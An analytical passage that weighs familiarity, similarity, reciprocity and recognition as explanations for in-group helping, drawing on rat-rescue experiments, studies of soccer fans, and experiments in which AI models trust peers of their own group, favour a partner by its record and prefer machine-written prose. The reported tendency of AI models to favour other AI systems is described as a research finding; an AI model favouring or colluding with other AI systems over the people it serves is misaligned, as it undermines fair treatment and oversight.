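Chen's fourth script fits the recognition account best, because a partner's record and its group favor different choices, and the stronger models choose by the record. But the outsider had been generous to the agent that was now choosing, so an agent that simply repays whoever gave to it would behave the same way. Showing that agents look for helpers would require an outsider that had been generous only to third parties.

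The rat experiments fit familiarity as the cue for helping. The free rats had no evidence that the strangers were helpful, and the fostered rats preferred the strain they grew up with, which counts against similarity as the cue. Claude's response to a family label fits perceived similarity, as does the models' greater trust in peers from their own color group. Models could prefer machine-written prose because of a shared style, without recognizing either themselves or a helper.

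The experiments with soccer fans and national groups do not separate the explanations, because members of one's own group are usually more familiar, more similar and more likely to return help. The rats lived with a black-and-white cagemate for two weeks, but the researchers did not vary how that cagemate behaved, so the experiment does not show whether being helped by it matters. To test this, one could house white rats with black-and-white partners that either free them from a tube or leave them there. If both groups later freed black-and-white strangers equally often, familiarity would be enough. If only the rats with a helpful cagemate freed them, receiving help would matter too.
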